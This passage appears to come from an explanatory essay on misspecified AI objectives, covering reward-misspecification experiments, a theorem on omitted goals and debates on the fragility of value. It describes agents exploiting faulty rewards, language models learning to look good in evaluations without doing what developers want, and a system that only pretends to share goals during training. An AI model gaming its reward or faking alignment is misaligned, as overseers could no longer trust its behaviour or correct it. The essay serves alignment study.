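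Gaps can also help when there are only a few possible states. Anesi and Seidmann compare this to a judge who tells jurors not to compromise by convicting on a lesser offence they don't believe the defendant committed. As the number of equally likely states grows, the best rule approaches Holmström's cap.

If the decision-maker doesn't know how likely each state is and wants to guard against the worst case, a plain cap is no longer the best rule. For an adviser with an upward bias, McGovern and colleagues find that the best rule has up to three parts. It follows the adviser in low states, uses a different lottery for each state in the middle, and uses the same lottery for all high states. If the adviser's lowest preferred action is at least as high as the decision-maker's highest, the best rule is a single fixed action, as with the reversed adviser.

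The basic model has only one action, but real systems often make many decisions at once. McGovern and colleagues find conditions under which a decision-maker who doesn't know how the states are related does best with a separate rule for each decision. They also cite earlier work in which a limit on a weighted total does better, because the adviser can go further in one decision by holding back in another. NaviHealth's target for patients' total days was a limit of this kind.

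## Whether a nearly right objective is good enough

A cap works on an adviser whose bias stays the same. Designers of AI systems often have a harder problem, because their objective is only nearly right and they expect to give it to increasingly capable systems. More capable systems are also better at exploiting the errors in an objective, so one that is close enough for a weak system may not be safe to give to a stronger one.

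### Nine faulty rewards in four simulations

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents on deliberately faulty rewards in simulations of road traffic, pandemic policy and insulin treatment, and in the Atari game Riverraid. They also defined a true reward for each task, so they could check whether more capable agents earned more or less of it. They varied capability mostly by changing the size of the neural network, and in some cases by training the agent longer or giving it finer control or better information.

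The faulty rewards fall into three types. In a misweighting, the proxy reward covers the same goals as the true reward but gets their relative importance wrong, for example by giving too little weight to acceleration, which increases a car's emissions. An ontological error measures a goal by the wrong quantity, such as judging congestion by average speed instead of commute time. A scope error measures a goal over too small an area, as when a city monitors only its highways and pushes the congestion onto local streets.

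| Task | Fault in the reward | Type | True reward fell as networks grew | Sudden shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Acceleration penalised too little | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Lane changes penalised too little | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Health cost penalised too little | Misweighting | No | No |
| Riverraid | Smooth movement given too little weight | Misweighting | No | No |
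| Traffic | Speed used instead of commute time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Political cost ignored | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | Ontological | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk used instead of cost | Ontological | Yes | No |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |

As the networks grew, the true reward fell for only one of the four wrong weights, but for four of the other five errors. The exception among those five was the shooting penalty. Under it, larger networks shot less but flew better, and they survived long enough to earn more points by passing checkpoints.

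These results cover only the effect of network size, so they make wrong weights look safer than they are. In Riverraid, longer training with too little weight on smooth movement first raised the true reward and then lowered it, the same pattern Gao and colleagues found with learned rewards. One of the researchers also labelled traffic policies as acceptable or problematic by comparing their true rewards. Excluding ambiguous cases, 16 of the 22 policies trained with wrong weights were labelled problematic, including a majority under each of the two weightings. The label means only that a policy did poorly compared with others, but the count shows that a wrong weight can do harm that doesn't grow with the network.

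The distinction between the types is also unclear. Ignoring political cost is equivalent to giving it a weight of zero, though Pan and colleagues count it as an ontological error. Similarly, the proxy in the insulin case ignores the price of insulin, while the true reward is the expected cost to a patient who can't easily afford treatment. At $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, extra insulin pays for itself only if it prevents at least one visit per 4,200 units. Larger networks lowered the patient's risk but used so much insulin that the treatment cost more overall. If both cases count as weights of zero, leaving a goal out did harm in both, compared with one of the four cases where a goal was given too little weight.

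### Why the harm can start suddenly

In four of the five harmful cases, the true reward dropped sharply once the network passed a certain size. The clearest example used average speed instead of commute time as the reward. Smaller networks let a car merge onto the highway, which slowed the traffic there slightly, while larger ones stopped the car on the ramp.

Suppose 20 cars are on a one-kilometre stretch of highway and another is waiting to join them. If the waiting car never merges, its commute lasts until the simulation ends after ten minutes.

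| | The car merges | The car stops on the ramp |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the highway cars | 22 m/s | 25 m/s |
| Speed of the ramp car | 20 m/s | 0 m/s |
| Average speed (proxy) | 21.9 m/s | 23.8 m/s |
| Average commute (true goal) | 46 s | 67 s |

Stopping the car raises the average speed by 9% and lengthens the average commute by 46%. An agent doesn't reach this policy by merging a little better each time, so steady improvement in smaller networks doesn't help predict it.

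Checking whether the proxy usually agrees with the true reward wouldn't have given much warning either. The two were positively correlated in most of the harmful cases, even for fully trained agents. Pan and colleagues therefore tested detectors that compare an agent's actions with those of a trusted, moderately good policy. One detector rated a problematic policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one 81% and 89% of the time for the two wrong traffic weights, but only 45% of the time, worse than chance, when the reward ignored political cost. Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task.

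### What happens to a goal with no weight

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) prove in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* that leaving something out of an objective can be disastrous. In their model, people want more of several attributes of the world, but resources are limited. The designer can include only some of these attributes in the objective, and the system maximizes the score for those.

"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a service that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. If they reward only revenue and engagement, the total value rises at first but eventually falls below where it started. The same happens whichever two of the four attributes they reward.

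The theorem requires that any sufficiently large change to the world be either impossible or undesirable. This holds, for example, when each additional unit of an attribute matters less than the one before. It also requires that at least one omitted attribute be able to fall far enough. Under these conditions, a system that fully optimises an incomplete objective will push people's utility below any given level.

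Among all the possible states of the world with at least a given level of utility, one has the highest proxy score. From that state, the system can take a little from an omitted attribute and use the freed resources to increase one that the objective includes. This raises the proxy score, so the new state must fall below the given level of utility. A system that keeps raising its score will therefore end up below that level, however low it is.

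A smaller version of the example shows how leaving out a goal differs from giving it the wrong weight. Suppose people care only about revenue x and well-being y, and x + y can't be more than zero. The loss from each doubles with every unit it falls, so the total loss is 2^(−x) + 2^(−y). The service starts with revenue at −2 and well-being at 2, which gives a loss of 4.25. The best point is 0 for both, with a loss of 2. A system rewarded only for revenue keeps going past that point. At revenue 5 the loss is about 32, and at revenue 10 it is about 1,024.

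Suppose the designer includes well-being but gives it a weight of w when the right weight is 1. The system stops where people's loss is √w + 1/√w.

| Weight on well-being | Revenue where the system stops | People's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 2.003 |
| 1/4 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 1/16 | 2 | 4.25 |
| 1/1,000,000 | about 10 | 1,000 |
| 0 | it never stops | unlimited |

A weight that is 10% too low adds almost nothing to the loss, and the system does more good than harm as long as the weight is above a sixteenth of the right one. The loss can grow without limit only if the weight is zero. Even that depends on the theorem's second condition, because if well-being couldn't fall below −2, the loss from a system that ignored it could never exceed its starting value of 4.25.

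Wrong weights do more damage when a system can swap one good for another at a constant rate. Suppose it can make ten units in total, split between two goods that people value at 3 and 1 per unit. If the objective values them at 1 and 3, the system makes only the second good, and people get a total value of 10, the lowest possible, instead of 30. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) uses a similar case to argue that wrong trade-offs can be enough to cause a partial catastrophe, even when the objective omits nothing.

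Some researchers think omissions are unavoidable. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) argues that as an AI agent gains more tools, the number of things that can go well or badly grows with the number of tool combinations, while the number of checks grows at most in proportion to the number of tools. Ten tools form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, so a designer with ten checks per tool could check every pair in the first case but only about a fifth in the second. The argument is weaker for rewards learned from people's overall judgements, because a rater can mark down an answer for a fault nobody listed. The fault may then get some weight in the reward, even if it is too little.

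### Keeping omitted goals safe

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest having the system leave unchanged every attribute that its proxy objective doesn't mention, so that any gain in the proxy score is a real gain. But the system would have to avoid affecting many things that nobody has listed, and researchers don't yet know how to make it do this reliably.

The designer could also revise the objective as the world changes. In the small example, the designer would reward revenue while it is scarce and stop the system when the two attributes are equal. For this to work, the system must not waste resources or change the world faster than people can respond, and it must let them change its objective. If it could destroy well-being for a negligible gain in revenue, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately.

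Combining the two methods gives the strongest result. At each step, the designer mentions only the attributes that matter most and least at the margin, and the system holds everything else fixed. In the model, this process eventually reaches the best possible state.

Designers can also limit how hard a system optimises. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists the theorem alongside the stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues as work on this approach.

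### Human values without boredom

Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar claim about the whole future in the 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, arguing that a future not shaped by goals inherited reliably and in detail from human morality "will contain almost nothing of worth". A mind with nearly all human values but without our dislike of repetition might spend the rest of time replaying one excellent experience. A mind that valued the feeling of discovery but not real discoveries would produce only the feeling. Yudkowsky accepts that some omissions would do less damage but thinks any one of several others would ruin the future.

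The argument assumes that valuable things come about only if something powerful values them. A participant in the online discussion of *On the fragility of values* objects that the modern world produces a lot of carbon dioxide although nobody is trying to maximise it, so good things could also arise as by-products. But carbon dioxide comes from burning fuel for energy that people want, and nobody has shown that a system that didn't care about friendship or variety would likewise produce them while pursuing its goals.

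Yudkowsky is still pessimistic. In a 2025 book quoted in *IABIED Book Review*, he and Nate Soares argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone will die.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replies that these examples set a value to zero and so reveal little about smaller errors. Programs that learn from photographs of faces rarely leave out the nose, even though human faces could be called fragile because one without a nose looks wrong. A child drawing a face from memory might leave out the nose, much as someone writing down human values from memory might forget boredom.

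People's values also differ, and even one person might reach different conclusions depending on how they reflected. Grace therefore pictures human values as a region instead of a point. If an AI with values in that region decided the future, the result would be no worse, on average, than if another person did. The questions are then how close an AI's values must be, which nobody knows, and how close training can get them.

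Much of this disagreement is about how to measure closeness. Omitting boredom removes only one item from a list of values, but it greatly raises the score of an endlessly repeated experience. *On the fragility of values* considers a system that maximises the right objective, U, plus an unwanted extra, W. If W never differs by more than one point between any two outcomes, the system will never give up more than one point of U for it. If one point of U matters little, the resulting future is nearly as good as possible. Measured by how much the scores of outcomes change, an objective that omits boredom is not close to the right one.

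AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* challenges the idea that human differences are harmless. Classical utilitarians want to maximize happiness and minimize suffering, while negative utilitarians want only to reduce suffering. The two are alike in many ways, but if they could reshape the universe, classical utilitarians would fill it with bliss and negative utilitarians would leave it empty. This shows that another person's values might be bad enough to worry about, but it is again a case of omitting a value, since strict negative utilitarianism gives happiness zero weight.

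A more serious weakness of the analogy with faces is that a program that generates faces imitates typical examples, whereas an optimiser looks for the highest-scoring outcome, which may resemble nothing in its training data. Gao and colleagues suspected that reward models fail on such unfamiliar answers. Grace expects more data to bring an AI's values closer to ours, but in Aouad and colleagues' theory, the achievable gain grows very slowly with the number of comparisons.

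Simulations by Pan and colleagues partly support each side. Most of the wrong weights they tested did not become more harmful as networks grew, as Grace would expect, but the lane-change penalty shows that even a wrong weight can cause a sudden loss when the agent is capable. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), faulty rewards rarely make a large language model fail completely, but the model learns to look good in evaluations without doing what developers want. Grace concedes that a system that only pretended to share people's goals during training could have almost any values, in which case its good behaviour would be weak evidence of its values.

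### When a near miss is worse than a complete one

Brian Tomasik, in an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, argues that an AI with almost human values could produce a worse outcome than Yudkowsky's usual example, an AI that cares only about paperclips and fills the universe with them. An AI that has learned to care about minds has a reason to create minds that can suffer, while a paperclip maximiser has no particular reason to.

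One of Tomasik's examples is an AI with a perfect copy of human values but the wrong sign, like the reward in the GPT-2 bug. Suppose the future would otherwise contain a millionth of the maximum possible suffering. An AI that opposes suffering can prevent at most that millionth, while a reversed one would create the maximum. On this simple calculation, giving an AI the goal of reducing suffering does more harm than good if the chance of a reversal is above one in a million.

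A reversed sign is a near miss only in that the code change is tiny. The resulting preferences are as far as possible from the intended ones, so this is an error of direction. The GPT-2 run makes the possibility harder to dismiss because the error lasted until training ended, but Tomasik calls the example a toy and notes that independent checks would reduce the risk.

His other example is closer to an error of degree. People ask an AI to fill the universe with happy minds, but it gets the idea of happiness slightly wrong, so the minds suffer from severe depression or anxiety. If a perfect mind has a well-being of 1 and a flawed one −0.1, a trillion flawed minds have a total well-being of −100 billion, while a universe of paperclips has zero. The error in each mind is modest, but the total harm grows with the number of minds the AI makes.

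Tomasik expects an AI able to build minds across galaxies to understand what people had meant, but he doubts that it would necessarily care, even if those minds were miserable. He is also unsure whether near misses are worse overall than completely unrelated goals. An AI with roughly human values might avoid creating the worst agony, while a paperclip maximiser might run simulations of suffering minds if they were useful to it. Pan and colleagues' experiments don't settle this comparison, because they included no agent with a completely unrelated goal.

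People's good intentions sometimes cause harm that indifference would not. Tomasik notes that in some Buddhist communities, the custom of freeing captive animals has become a business in which hunters trap animals so that others can buy and release them.

The risk of a near miss would be close to zero if nobody tried to give AI human values, and zero if the attempt succeeded perfectly. It peaks in between, so further alignment research could raise or lower it depending on which side of the peak we are on. Tomasik suggests studying how to avoid near misses in particular. Foundational Research Institute's *Suffering focused AI safety* (2016) offers a reason for optimism, which is that avoiding a set of terrible outcomes should be easier than hitting one very specific good one.

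### Whether value has a ceiling

The loss from a nearly right objective also depends on how the value of the future grows with its size. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse examine this in Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025). They assign a value of 0 to extinction and 1 to roughly the best future humanity could achieve, and call a future "mostly great" if its value is above 0.5. A mostly great future is therefore better than a coin toss between the best future and extinction.

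On a linear view, value grows in proportion to the resources put to good use, while on a bounded view it approaches a ceiling. In the table, one well-used star system gets halfway to the ceiling. A joint bounded view subtracts the bad from the good before applying the ceiling, and a separate bounded view applies a ceiling to each before subtracting. A star system full of suffering is as bad as a well-used one is good.

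| Use of 10²² star systems | Linear | Bounded, joint | Bounded, separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All used well | 1 | about 1 | about 1 |
| 1% used well, the rest empty | 0.01 | about 1 | about 1 |
| One used well, the rest empty | almost 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 99% used well, 1% full of suffering | 0.98 | about 1 | about 0 |
| One full of suffering, the rest used well | about 1 | about 1 | 0.5 |

If an AI leaves people 1% of the universe, the outcome is good enough on either bounded view but loses 99% of the value on the linear view. If an AI uses nearly everything well but allows a little suffering, the outcome is fine on the linear view but disastrous on the view that good and bad have separate ceilings. Only the joint view is easy to satisfy whenever at least 1% of the star systems are used well.

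MacAskill and Moorhouse find the joint view hard to believe. If vast amounts of good and bad cancelled out exactly, adding one happy star system would turn a future as bad as extinction into a mostly great one. The ceiling in a bounded view could also apply to the whole universe, including any distant civilisations. Humanity's contribution would then be such a small part of the total that value would be almost linear again.

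They also argue that on a linear view, using all the resources isn't enough, because the best uses are probably far better than most others. In one survey, over half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. A system that put its resources to an ordinary good use could therefore miss most of the possible value.

If a future contains only good things and their values add up, a system that gets the value of each right to within a factor of 1.1 will achieve at least 1/1.1², or about 83%, of the best possible total. This guarantee fails when there are harms to subtract. Suppose a project brings benefits of 100 and harms of 105. A system that counts harms at 90% of their true size will calculate a net gain of 5.5 and go ahead, repeating the project a billion times if it can, although each repetition is really a net loss of 5. This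 example partly answers Grace, who asked what a slight but disastrous difference in values would look like.

Another of MacAskill and Moorhouse's models treats value as a product of factors such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each between 0 and 1. Six factors of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78, but their product is 0.02. This supports Yudkowsky's view that almost entirely omitting one factor can destroy most of the value. Smaller errors do less damage, as Grace would expect, since the product of six factors of 0.95 is 0.74. But small errors add up when there are many factors, and a hundred factors of 0.99 have a product of 0.37.

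The linear view has implications that many people would reject. It implies that a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than the certainty of a peaceful and happy civilisation that stays in our solar system. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge this, and consider someone who gives equal credence to a linear view and two bounded ones. If the solar-system civilisation is worth 0.0001 on the linear view and 0.8 on each of the others, its average value is 0.53, which is still mostly great. But this average assumes that the gap between extinction and the best future matters equally on every view. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the gap should count for more on the linear view, which would lower the average.

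A future worth 1% of the best possible one could still be far better than the present. So whether an objective is good enough depends partly on whether we compare its results with the best alternative or with having no such system. The same choice of baseline mattered in the reminder model.

The claim that great futures are a narrow target also assumes that nobody makes a serious, coordinated effort to reach them. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, but aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. Designers who train a system on human values are also aiming at a target, so its narrowness alone doesn't show that they will miss.
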